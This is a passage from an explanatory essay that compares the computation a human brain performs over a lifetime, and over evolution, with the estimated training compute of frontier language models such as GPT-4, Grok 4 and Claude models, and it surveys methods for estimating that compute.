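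Cotra notes that conception may be a more appropriate starting point than birth, because that is when genes begin to direct the building of a brain, but that the change would make no material difference. Nine more months at the full adult rate would add 2.5% to a 30-year total and 4% to an 18-year one. The true addition is smaller, because a fetal brain does much less than an adult's. According to measurements collected in *Approximate Invariance of Metabolic Energy per Synapse during Development in Mammalian Brains* (Karbowski, 2012), the human frontal cortex eight to ten weeks before birth has about a fifteenth of the adult density of synapses and uses glucose at about a quarter of the adult rate.

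Sleep takes up about a third of an adult's life and about half of a small child's. Excluding it would cut the 30-year total from 9.5 × 10^23 to roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP and roughly halve the total for the first five years. There is a good case for including it, since neurons keep firing during sleep and the brain appears to consolidate memories then. A model's training compute also includes every operation in the run, including second or third passes over the same data.

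Children's brains are more active than adults', which raises the total. In Karbowski's data, synapse density peaks between the ages of one and four, at about 1.5 times the adult level in the frontal cortex, 1.8 times in the visual cortex and 1.9 times in the temporal cortex. The review *Dendritic Spine Initiation in Brain Development, Learning and Diseases* describes an electron microscope study of 21 brains from people who died at ages from birth to 90. Synapse density was already in the adult range in newborns, peaked at one to two years at about 50% above the adult average, and then fell until age 16.

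Studies of the prefrontal cortex suggest that synapse numbers peak later there and decline for longer. *Postnatal development of layer III pyramidal cells*, which compares marmosets with people, cites evidence that the tiny protrusions carrying most excitatory synapses are densest there at age three, and that the brain keeps removing them into the third decade of life. These details matter little for the total, because even twice the adult number of synapses throughout childhood would only double it.

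Energy use follows a similar pattern. According to *Glucose metabolism impairment as a hallmark of progressive myoclonus epilepsies*, a child's brain reaches the adult rate of glucose use at age two and twice that rate at three or four. It stays at that level until nine and then declines. Karbowski's figures for age three and a half are 2.1 to 2.2 times the adult rate. *Using the Gibbs Function as a Measure of Human Brain Development Trends* puts the peak at about four to five years, both per gram of tissue and for the whole brain.

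Suppose the number of operations is proportional to glucose use. If the brain uses glucose at the adult rate on average until age three and a half, at double that rate until nine, and then at a steadily falling rate that reaches the adult level at 18, the 18-year total rises by a factor of 1.6 and the 30-year total by a factor of 1.3. These increases are probably too large. The same review of glucose metabolism reports that a six-year-old's brain uses only 25% more oxygen than a young adult's, and cells get far more usable energy from glucose when they burn it with oxygen. Some of the surplus glucose probably goes into growth. Karbowski finds that glucose use per synapse in the visual and temporal cortex rises to two or three times its usual level during later childhood, when the cortex also reaches its greatest volume and thickness, and suggests that building tissue uses the extra energy.

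Multiplying the correction for synapses by the correction for energy would largely double-count the same difference. Karbowski's main result is that energy use per synapse stays roughly constant through development, so the extra synapses account for most of a child's extra energy use.

Assuming that neurons also fire more often when synapses are denser gives a somewhat larger correction. Karbowski fitted a model of brain metabolism to his data, and for the frontal cortex it implies about 0.6 spikes per second in adults and 1.1 at the childhood peak. The number of spikes arriving at synapses would then peak at about 2.6 times the adult level. Interpolating linearly between the ages he lists gives an average of just under twice the adult level over the first 18 years. The fit rests on nine data points, and this is the largest adjustment that the measurements support. Leaving out time spent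 asleep would cancel most of the adjustment.

### Evolution as the brain's training

These corrections are tiny compared with the one that would follow if evolution, and not childhood, was the brain's training. Cotra estimated how many operations that would involve. The first animals with neurons lived roughly 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 10^16 seconds. For the amount of computation going on at any moment, she starts from nematodes, a group of small worms. About 10^21 of them are alive today, and she assumes that each performs about 10,000 FLOP/s:

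10^21 worms × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^25 FLOP/s

10^25 FLOP/s × 10^16 s = 10^41 FLOP

The brains of all humans alive today together perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms. But far fewer people were alive for most of human history, so Cotra assumes the typical ancestor was something like a worm. Her total is 17 orders of magnitude larger than the lifetime total. If it were the right figure for humans, the compute ratio for Grok 4 would be about 5 × 10^-15 instead of 500.

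Two later critiques would change this number, but neither brings it near 10^24. Ahuja and Schmidt's 2023 draft, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, converts all the energy the Earth has received from the sun into operations. This gives 6 × 10^40 FLOP at the efficiency of the human brain and 2 × 10^40 at that of the whole human body. They treat both as upper limits, since most of that energy went to things that compute less efficiently than people do. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the number may be too low. Cotra counts only what happens in nervous systems, but rerunning evolution on a computer would also require simulating the environment, and the compute needed for that may not be negligible.

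The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that most animal behaviour is encoded in the genome rather than produced by clever learning. Animals start life with highly structured connections between neurons, which let them learn very fast. This would explain why young animals don't need the enormous numbers of labelled examples that artificial networks do, which many researchers instead attribute to better ways of learning without labels. On Zador's view, a lifetime of learning is closer to a short final adjustment than to a full training run. Comparing it with the whole training of a model therefore leaves out evolution's contribution and makes the brain look more efficient than it is.

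### The genome as source code

Byrnes rejects the comparison between evolution and training. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* he uses the example of a program that learns to play Pac-Man, and matches its parts to a person's as follows:

| Person | Pac-Man program |
|---|---|
| Genome | The code for training and running the program |
| Learning during life | Training |
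| How the adult thinks and acts | The trained program |

Evolution does not appear in the table because the engineers who wrote the code have taken its place.

Byrnes gives several reasons to expect engineers to keep that role. People designed every learning algorithm in common use, and automated searches have only adjusted a few settings within those designs. Automated search works best for programs that need little compute to run but are too complicated to write by hand, such as an image classifier that must recognize every kind of truck. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on a few simple principles but often take weeks to run on a large cluster of machines. Byrnes also notes that people never stop learning. Someone holding a conversation constantly updates what they know, and would otherwise be like an amnesiac, so the learning algorithm is part of the working mind as well as part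 of the process that builds it.

Most of this is a prediction about how people will build general AI, and the lifetime count of operations would not change if it were wrong. The count depends only on the narrower claim in the table, that a genome is to an adult roughly what source code is to a trained model. We can check that claim against how much information a genome holds and how much a newborn can do.

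### What the genome can store

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each with four possible values, or two bits. The whole genome therefore holds about 6 × 10^9 bits, or 7.5 × 10^8 bytes, which is the figure Cotra uses. Only part of the genome concerns the brain.

A list of the brain's connections would be far longer than the genome. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) estimates that the list would take up to 10^15 bits. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) estimates 1.3 × 10^16 bits, using a 64-bit number to label each neuron, though 37 bits are enough to pick out one neuron among 10^11. Both works put the genome's shortfall at six orders of magnitude. Dividing 10^15 by the full genome's 6 × 10^9 bits gives a little over five, but only part of the genome shapes the brain. Neither list includes everything that learning changes, such as the exact strength of each synapse.

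Training a model, by contrast, produces a stored value for every parameter. At 16 bits each, Trinity Large's 400 billion parameters take up 6.4 × 10^12 bits, about a thousand times the capacity of the human genome. If evolution had trained the brain the way engineers train a model, the genome would have been too small to store the result. By Cotra's figures, evolution used more than 10^31 operations for each bit stored in the genome, so the size of her total mostly reflects how inefficient natural selection is as a search method.

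The small genome suggests a smaller count for evolution too. Cotra based one on a hypothetical model with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes, trained on examples lasting one to 32 years each, on the scale of a human generation. Her median estimate for training it is 3 × 10^33 FLOP, tens of millions of times less than her figure for evolution. She doubted that researchers could soon design such a compact model, because it would need millions of operations per parameter at each step, while present networks use between 1 and 100. She also observed that mice and people have genomes of essentially the same size, so people's greater capability doesn't come from a larger store of inherited information.

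A short program can still have large effects. Zador argues that the genome holds the wiring diagram in compressed form, as rules that unfold during development, so it does not need to list every connection. He calls this constraint the *genomic bottleneck*. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* describes an artificial version in which a small network stands in for the genome and generates the connection strengths of a much larger one. It imitates the molecules on the surfaces of neurons that help determine which cells connect. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) uses artificial networks to study how a simple genome could produce a circuit with trillions of connections that already works at birth.

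Compressed rules can specify a pattern that repeats across millions of neurons, or a circuit that every member of the species shares, but not what a particular person will need to know about their language, neighbours and century.

### What newborns can do

Many animals have skills that nobody taught them. Shuvaev and colleagues mention that spiders build webs, whales swim and monkeys fear snakes soon after birth. *Complex computation from developmental priors* adds that hatchling turtles head for the sea and mice react to a looming shape, and cites evidence that human fetuses respond to face-like patterns. Cotra suggests that babies may also start with some grasp of how languages are structured, how edges separate objects, and how things move and fall.

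Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, makes the general case for innate mental machinery in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). More than 90% of human genes are active while the brain develops, many of them only at particular places or times. The basic structure of the brain still forms before birth in mice that cannot send signals across synapses, the main route by which experience reaches the brain. Human infants can track objects and reason about them to some extent. Marcus accepts that nobody knows exactly what machinery people start with, or how much of it serves one purpose, such as language, and how much serves many.

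This evidence rules out a blank brain at birth, but it is weaker evidence that evolution did most of the training. A gene can be active in the brain because every cell needs it, so the 90% figure is a poor measure of how much knowledge the genome contains. The experiment on mice shows that brains can assemble their large-scale structure without experience, but not that they can acquire skills that way. The animals with the most impressive abilities at birth are also not the ones whose learning people compare with AI. Spiders never build much beyond their webs, while humans gain even basic skills, such as reaching for a cup, after birth.

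Reading, algebra and programming are too recent for evolution to have built special circuits for them. Someone who learns them relies on inherited abilities that evolved for other purposes, and must get the rest from experience.

Inheritance may have some of its strongest effects on what a child pays attention to and wants. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes how Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which starts out much like an untrained network, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which supplies goals and rewards. A preference for face-like patterns takes very little information to specify, but it keeps an infant looking at faces, from which the learning subsystem can learn to tell people apart and read their expressions.

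On this account, evolution produced the learning rule and the reward signals, and training happens during an individual's lifetime. This fits the genome's size better than Zador's emphasis on encoded behaviour does, at least for people, and it still explains why animals learn quickly.

The lifetime total omits the computation needed to produce human drives. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), a LessWrong post, describes hunger, pain, curiosity and the social drives as the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection, in which each organism's life was one trial. AI developers who want similar drives must design them, search for them or have a model learn them. A curiosity reward may be simple enough to rediscover with little computation, but drives more closely fitted to human life would probably take more.

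Evolution's compute corresponds to the compute engineers use for research before the final training run, including experiments and failed runs, which the usual figure for training compute leaves out. Someone who wants to know how much search it took to produce the human mind should count evolution and compare it with the whole history of AI research. A single lifetime is the better match for one final training run.

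### How many lives it takes to make a champion

Even if evolution is excluded, one lifetime might be too few to count when estimating the learning behind some human abilities. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in an online discussion that, for many abilities, nobody can take a single brain and train it to the required level. Society has to train many people and reject most of them. By contrast, a single training run of DeepMind's MuZero produces a program that plays Go, chess or shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) at world-champion level.

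Gwern gives three estimates of how many people it takes to produce one human Go champion. The upper limit is the combined population of China, South Korea and Japan, about 1.4 billion. The second estimate counts only people who know how to play, about 100 million. The third counts only the children who attend full-time Go schools hoping to turn professional. There are tens of thousands of them, and almost all fail. A champion stays on top for perhaps five to ten years before the process must produce another, whereas MuZero's play does not get worse after training.

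In general, if a fraction *p* of people reach some level of skill, it takes an average of 1/*p* lives to produce one person who does:

expected total = lifetime total ÷ *p*

Gwern guesses that one person in a hundred could become as good an artist as Parti, an image generator that Google announced in 2022. Counting all hundred lives would raise the total from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. Ten thousand lives for a Go champion come to 10^28 FLOP, and 1.4 billion lives come to 1.4 × 10^33. Gwern's lowest estimate counts only a few years of each pupil's life, so its total is several times lower than 10^28.

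Another participant in the discussion replied that Go professionals do many things besides play Go, such as cook, file their taxes, watch television and see in three dimensions. The participant argued that society produces champions as a by-product of people living their lives, so counting all those lives as Go training is misleading. The participant also noted that people judge painters against one another, so the high failure rate does not mean that the method is unreliable, and added that the AI total should include the tuning and discarded attempts that come before a successful run.

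Gwern was not persuaded, arguing that if somebody wants only a Go player, the time a human spends on taxes is wasted. The program's tuning is already finished, so the computation it took shrinks towards zero per use as the program stays in use, whereas each new human champion takes as much computation as the last. Gwern estimated that the research for a typical system takes 10 to 100 times the computation of the final run, and sometimes less than the final run, which is well below a factor of 10,000.

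Gwern's calculation and a lifetime total partly measure different things. Gwern's calculation estimates how much computation it takes to obtain a champion on demand, including the learning of pupils who tried and fell short. A lifetime total counts the operations one brain performed while it learned. For the champion, that is about 10^24, however many others tried.

Using the world championship as the standard also exaggerates how much selection there is. Only one person can be world champion, so doubling the number of pupils doubles Gwern's multiplier even if the best player gets no better. A fixed standard, such as beating a particular program, avoids this. Selection would still matter if that standard were high, because not everyone who trains would reach it. For ordinary adult abilities, *p* is close to 1 and the correction is negligible.

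A single human lifetime is a good basis for comparison in speech, vision, driving or routine office work. When a company compares a model with the best mathematicians or programmers, the human figure should either be multiplied to account for the people who tried and did not reach that level, or be accompanied by a statement that it describes someone who succeeded. A frontier language model can also write code, translate and answer medical questions, and hardly anyone is expert in all three, so matching its breadth might take a team. But no multiplier for the team would account for the many things its members can do that the model cannot.

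### Learning from other people's work

A student can learn in a year the calculus that mathematicians took centuries to develop. The lifetime total includes the student's year of work but not the mathematicians' centuries of work. Byrnes mentions culture as one reason that evolution took so long to produce a technological civilization. Early humans had no reason to share ideas if nobody was listening, and no reason to listen if nobody was sharing. AI programmers do not face that problem, because a culture full of ideas already exists, much of it in writing.

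Language models depend on that writing even more visibly than students do. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 12-year-old has heard about 100 million words, and a frontier language model trains on tens of trillions of tokens. The brain rate makes it possible to estimate roughly how much computation other people did to produce those words. Take 2 × 10^13 tokens for the model, at two tokens to a word. Cotra gives a good typing speed as slightly more than one word per second, so typing the text once would take about 10^13 seconds:

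10^13 s × 10^15 FLOP/s = 10^28 FLOP

This figure is 20 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. It leaves out time for thinking, research and revision, which would raise it, but some training text is copied, transcribed from speech or written by machines, and accounting for that would lower it.

The same calculation gives a much smaller number for the child. At Cotra's conversational speed of 2.5 words per second, speaking 100 million words takes 4 × 10^7 seconds, during which the brains of parents, teachers and friends perform 4 × 10^22 FLOP. The child's own brain has performed nearly ten times as much by the age of 12. Relative to its own computation, then, a language model draws on far more of other people's work than a child does.

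That comparison covers only the effort of producing the words. A parent who explains in one sentence why people wash their hands passes on the work of generations of doctors, and nobody has a good way to estimate how many operations that work took. The child also learns from what people do, the tools in the house and the layout of the town, none of which a word count includes.

MuZero learned Go without studying any human games, whereas a pupil at a Go school starts with openings and principles that players have refined over centuries. A comparison of their learning compute therefore includes all the computation MuZero used to discover how to play, but leaves out most of the computation people used to discover what the pupil is taught. Comparing a language model with a student is fairer in this respect because both learn from earlier people's work, though the model uses much more of it.

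Leaving culture out of both totals is therefore a convention that makes the figures usable, but it does not make the two learners' circumstances equal. Counting culture would mean adding the computation in teachers' brains to the student's total, and the computation in the brains of the people who wrote the training text to the model's. Evolution would also have to be counted on both sides, because the student, those writers and the engineers who wrote the code all owe their brains to the same 10^41 operations. With evolution included, the compute ratio would be 1 to within one part in 10^14 for both GPT-4 and Grok 4.

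## How much computation frontier models were trained with

Companies seldom publish the training compute of their leading models, so most figures are outside estimates. The best estimates are based on a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. When a company doesn't disclose these, researchers estimate compute from the chips it used, the money it spent or the model's test scores.

### Counting from parameters and tokens

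The rule that training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens comes from counting the operations a model performs with each parameter. To process a token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number from the previous layer and adds the product to a running sum, so this forward pass takes two operations per parameter.

The training algorithm then works backwards from the error in the model's prediction, making two calculations at every layer. The first finds how the error would change with the layer's inputs, which is needed to continue to the layer before. The second finds how the error would change with the layer's parameters, which determines how to adjust them. Each calculation again takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so the backward pass takes four operations per parameter, for a total of six with the forward pass.

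GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about a third of the central estimate of the human lifetime total. The rule leaves out the operations a model uses to compare each token with earlier ones in the same passage. These operations add only a few percent for GPT-3, which handled about 2,000 tokens at a time, but their share grows as passages get longer.

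Many recent models are sparse, meaning they divide most of their parameters into groups and use only a few groups for each token. Only the parameters used for each token, called active parameters, count toward training compute. In *Model size scaling in 2023–2031*, a LessWrong post, Vladimir Nesov (2026) considers a hypothetical leading model of 2026 with 10 trillion parameters, 1.3 trillion of them active. If it is trained on 120 tokens per active parameter, or about 1.6 × 10^14 tokens, the rule gives 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. Counting all 10 trillion parameters would give nearly eight times as much.

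Sparsity also makes each training operation more effective. Nesov interprets published experiments as showing that a model that uses an eighth of its parameters at a time performs as well as a non-sparse model trained with three times as much compute. For a model that uses a thirtieth, the figure is six times. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ in ability even if they were trained on equally good text.

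### Adding reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning compute is harder to estimate than pretraining compute because the model generates much of its own training data. Generating an attempt at a task takes two operations per active parameter for each token. Learning from the attempt takes another six, and having a reference model of the same size evaluate it takes two more, for a total of about ten. If the algorithm discards an attempt without learning from it, the total may be as low as two. Outsiders rarely know the number or length of a model's attempts.

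When reinforcement learning was a small part of training, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of total training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. An estimate that covered only pretraining would therefore have been at most about 10% too low. For later models, such an estimate could miss a large part of the total.

### Counting from chips and time

The other main method starts from the hardware:

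training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. Large pretraining runs commonly achieve 30% to 50%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

Press reports from 2023, which OpenAI has not confirmed, put GPT-4's training at about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak speed of 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Taking 95 days, or 8.2 × 10^6 seconds, and a utilization of one third gives

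25,000 × (8.2 × 10^6) × (3.1 × 10^14) × 0.33 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI has the same figure for GPT-4, also from the hardware and the length of the run.

Peak speed, one of the four inputs to the calculation, depends on the number format, because chips work faster on less precise numbers. Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100, performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit ones. Someone who knows the chips and the dates but not the number format can therefore be off by a factor of two. On Nvidia's newer Rubin chips the factor is 4.4, as Nesov points out in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026).

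Reinforcement learning makes utilization harder to guess. A model generates its attempts one token at a time, and the chips spend more of their time moving parameters in and out of memory than during pretraining. A compute estimate that assumes pretraining utilization for all of the training will probably be too high.

### Working back from money and test scores

If a developer reveals the cost of a training run, dividing it by the hourly price of renting a chip gives the number of chip-hours. Epoch AI did this for Mistral Large. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it used comments from Anthropic that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", which is so vague that the estimate ranges from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

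The weakest of the common methods estimates a model's training compute from its scores on standard tests, called benchmarks. Epoch AI collected scores for models whose compute it knew and, for each benchmark, fitted an S-shaped curve relating score to compute. For a model whose compute is undisclosed, it used each curve to find the compute that corresponds to the model's score, then took the median across all available benchmarks.

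To check the method, Epoch AI applied it to models with known compute, leaving each one out of the fit in turn. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. For Meta's Llama 3 405B, the method gave 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with a true figure of 3.8 × 10^25. For DeepSeek-V2, it gave 4.6 × 10^24, more than four times the true figure.

These checks used models of roughly the same period. As developers learn to get more from each operation, estimates based on a new model's scores will overstate the compute it used. Epoch AI gave this as its reason for not applying the method to Gemini 2.0 Pro, which Google released after the models used for the fit. It also excluded "reasoning" models, which are trained with extensive reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, because their scores may depend on compute differently.

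### Estimates from 2023 to 2026

Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP covers releases up to mid-2025 and rates each estimate as high-precision, low-precision or speculative. The best evidence for 2026 is an upper limit that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes this limit. Nesov has also guessed the training compute of Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's largest models.

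| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Confidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Chips and time | Low-precision | Epoch AI |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.6 × 10^25 | Test scores | Low-precision | Epoch AI |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Parameters and tokens | High-precision | Epoch AI |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Chips, time and company statements | High-precision | Epoch AI |
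| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25, possibly 2 × 10^26 or more | Test scores; cost for the higher figure | Low-precision | Epoch AI |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with other models | Speculative | Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Summary of known runs | Not rated | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Less than GPT-4.5, perhaps 5 × 10^25 | Indirect reasoning | Speculative | Epoch AI |
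| Most Claude models of 2026 | 2026 | Under 10^26 | Company statement | High, but only an upper limit | Kaplan |
| Mythos 5 | 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | Guess from hardware and prices | Speculative | Nesov |

xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (Epoch AI, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025). The compute estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4 differ by less than 10%, which is too little to tell which training run was larger.

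Two methods give very different estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute. Its scores suggest 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but estimates based on cost are higher. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train and expects that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less. Grok 4's training therefore bought about 10^18 FLOP per dollar. At that price, even the $200 million that Epoch AI uses as an illustrative cost for pretraining GPT-4.5 would buy 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The estimate from scores may be too low because GPT-4.5 had much less reinforcement learning than the reasoning models.

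Estimates for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, differ even more. Epoch AI estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from test scores. Nesov estimated about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly five times as much, from the hardware OpenAI probably had in late 2023 and early 2024.

Public knowledge of training compute has become worse since then. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, warns that outside estimates can be off by up to a factor of 30. Half of the models have no estimate, and most of those are frontier models. Almost none of the leading models of the past year has even a rough estimate. Ritchie wants companies to publish the numbers, which they must already know to report to regulators.

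Extending old trends is a poor way to fill the gap. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth had continued from Grok 4, the largest run would have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. No estimate in the table is close to that, although a secret run could be. The trend also tracks the runs with the most compute, which don't always produce the best models. Most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute.

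### Why GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5

Before GPT-5, OpenAI increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. Another hundredfold increase would have put GPT-5 at about 2 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, because OpenAI focused on reinforcement learning and other post-training on a smaller model.

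Epoch AI gives no number for GPT-5. Three times GPT-4's compute is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and most of the best models of the period stayed below that, so about 5 × 10^25 FLOP is a reasonable guess for GPT-5, but only a guess. Nesov thinks GPT-5.1 came from the same pretraining run as GPT-4o, which he estimates used more than 10^26 FLOP.

Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The techniques behind reasoning models then made post-training far more effective. Epoch AI estimates that a model using them could match the performance of one with ten times as much pretraining compute. In its illustration, the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls from $202 million to $22 million, with $2 million spent on post-training in each case. Epoch AI calls the factor of ten rough because it is based on limited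 data and varies from test to test.

Data that Anthropic later published fit this account. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), GPT-4.5 predicts text better after pretraining than OpenAI's reasoning model o3, but scores lower on Anthropic's index of general capability (137 against 149). Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predict text almost equally well, but their capability scores rise from 130 to 133 to 140. Something other than better pretraining produced those gains, most likely reinforcement learning.

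The new techniques let OpenAI improve on GPT-4.5 with less compute. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't apply them to GPT-4.5 itself mostly because it lacked time. A larger model takes longer to run through each practice task, so each experiment costs more, and good tasks take time to design and collect. OpenAI was also under pressure to release a model soon, because Anthropic's models were beating its own at programming and people had expected a GPT-5 since 2023. OpenAI may also have wanted a model that was cheap to serve, but Epoch AI doubts that this was decisive, since a company can train a small model to imitate a large one.

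Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining after eight months, and any further increase would add heavily to the total. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5, unless OpenAI ran short of good data or practice tasks. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but there is no public figure for its training compute to test the prediction against.

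### Anthropic's disclosure

Kaplan wrote on December 4, 2026, that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and many with considerably less. He said public estimates had typically been too high and attributed the low totals to algorithmic progress.

The limit appears to include reinforcement learning. backslashN reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed on X that the limit covers post-training. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 describes it as a limit on the compute of a single training run (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026), so it would not cover experiments.

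Kaplan's statement is better evidence than any outside estimate because Anthropic knows its own totals, but it is vague. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP and one trained with nine times as much would both fit it, and Kaplan did not say which models were the exceptions. Anthropic also had a policy reason to make the statement, since it wants lawmakers to lower the compute threshold in US rules from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. That is a good reason to read the wording closely, though it hardly suggests that the limit is false.

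Nesov argues in his comment that the word "most" in the statement allows for Mythos and the related Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, to have used more than 10^26 FLOP. He takes the statement to mean that some other Opus models, probably versions 4.5 to 4.8, used less than that. This surprised him because he had estimated that the initial pretraining of the Opus 4 series used 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

His revision shows how loosely the public evidence constrains these figures. The price of using a model gives a clue to its number of active parameters, because the cost of processing a token rises with that number. But the clue depends on how efficiently the company runs its chips. Nesov had assumed 60% to 70% of the hardware's capacity, which pointed to about 650 billion active parameters. With 120 tokens for each of them, the standard rule gives

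6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^13) ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

He now guesses an efficiency of about 40%, 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each:

6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) ≈ 7 × 10^25 FLOP

The total speed of the assumed hardware falls by the same factor of four. Nesov had assumed the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips working with 8-bit numbers, and now assumes 25,000 working with 16-bit numbers, each at half the speed. Both versions are compatible with Anthropic's prices, and only Kaplan's statement favours the lower one.

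The same correction would lower the estimate for Mythos 5. Nesov put that model at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP while believing that it had used at most about four times the pretraining compute of Opus 4. Four times the revised Opus figure is only about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which he also uses for Fable 5 when working through what the disclosure might imply. He has cut his forecast for Anthropic's next, larger model from 6 × 10^27 to about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Anthropic has postponed that model's pretraining until January 2027.

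The guess of 1.3 × 10^27 for Mythos 5 is best treated as superseded, and a few times 10^26 is more plausible. Even the lower guess would make Mythos 5 an exception to Kaplan's claim about "most" models. If that claim is right, a typical Claude model of 2026 used less compute than Grok 3 did in early 2025, despite being far more capable.

The disclosure also casts doubt on earlier projections. In May 2025 Epoch AI expected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in a cautious scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. Most of Anthropic's models will not be among them. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP.

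### What the final run leaves out

These figures all leave out the runs a company abandons and the many smaller experiments it does to choose a model's design, data and settings. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, reinforcement learning and producing training data use so much of it.

Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, including final runs, at roughly $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. If training GPT-4.5 cost between $200 million and $500 million, that was 4% to 10% of the 2024 budget. The rest also paid for work on other models, so it can't all be assigned to GPT-4.5. Still, the proportion is in line with Gwern's guess that research takes 10 to 100 times the computation of a final run.

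GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop in total, because OpenAI ran many more experiments.

Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. It spent $433 million in all of 2023. At Grok 4's price of 10^18 FLOP per dollar, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $100 million, or 1% of Anthropic's spending in that 2026 quarter. Newer chips would probably make it cheaper. Much of the spending goes to serving customers, so one run must use more than 1% of research compute. Still, the company's total compute has clearly grown much faster than the compute used in its typical final training run.

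Training compute is harder to count when one model writes training data for another. Suppose a large model with 1.3 trillion active parameters writes a trillion tokens for a smaller one to learn from. At two operations per parameter per token, writing them takes 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, a small addition to a training run of nearly 10^26 FLOP. But the large model needed its own training to write useful data, and that may have taken several times 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI raises the question of whether the smaller model's total should include that training, and there is no agreed answer. Including all of it would be excessive if the large model also has thousands of other uses, but including none understates the compute needed to produce the smaller model.

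This may already affect the Claude figures. Nesov suspects that Anthropic made Opus 4.8 partly by training an earlier Opus model to imitate Mythos 5. If so, Opus 4.8 could have stayed under 10^26 FLOP while benefiting from a training run that exceeded that amount.

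## How the ratio changes with the brain estimate

The compute ratio, R, is a model's training compute, C, divided by the product of the brain rate, F, and the learning span, T:

R = C ÷ (F × T)

In base-10 logarithms, the formula is

log R = log C − log F − log T

For Grok 4 at the central brain rate, this gives 26.7 − 15 − 9 = 2.7, or a ratio of 500. The logarithm is positive if the model used more operations than the person, negative if it used fewer, and zero if they used the same number.

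Changing any of the three terms by a given factor changes the ratio by the same factor, up or down. Raising the brain rate tenfold, for example, lowers the ratio as much as cutting training compute to a tenth. The brain rate matters most in the comparison only because it is much less certain than the other two terms.

### Ratios for seven brain rates

The table uses a learning span of 10^9 seconds. The middle column of ratios is for 10^26 FLOP, the limit Kaplan gave for most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

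| Brain rate (FLOP/s) | One argument for this rate | 2 × 10^25 FLOP (GPT-4) | 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) |
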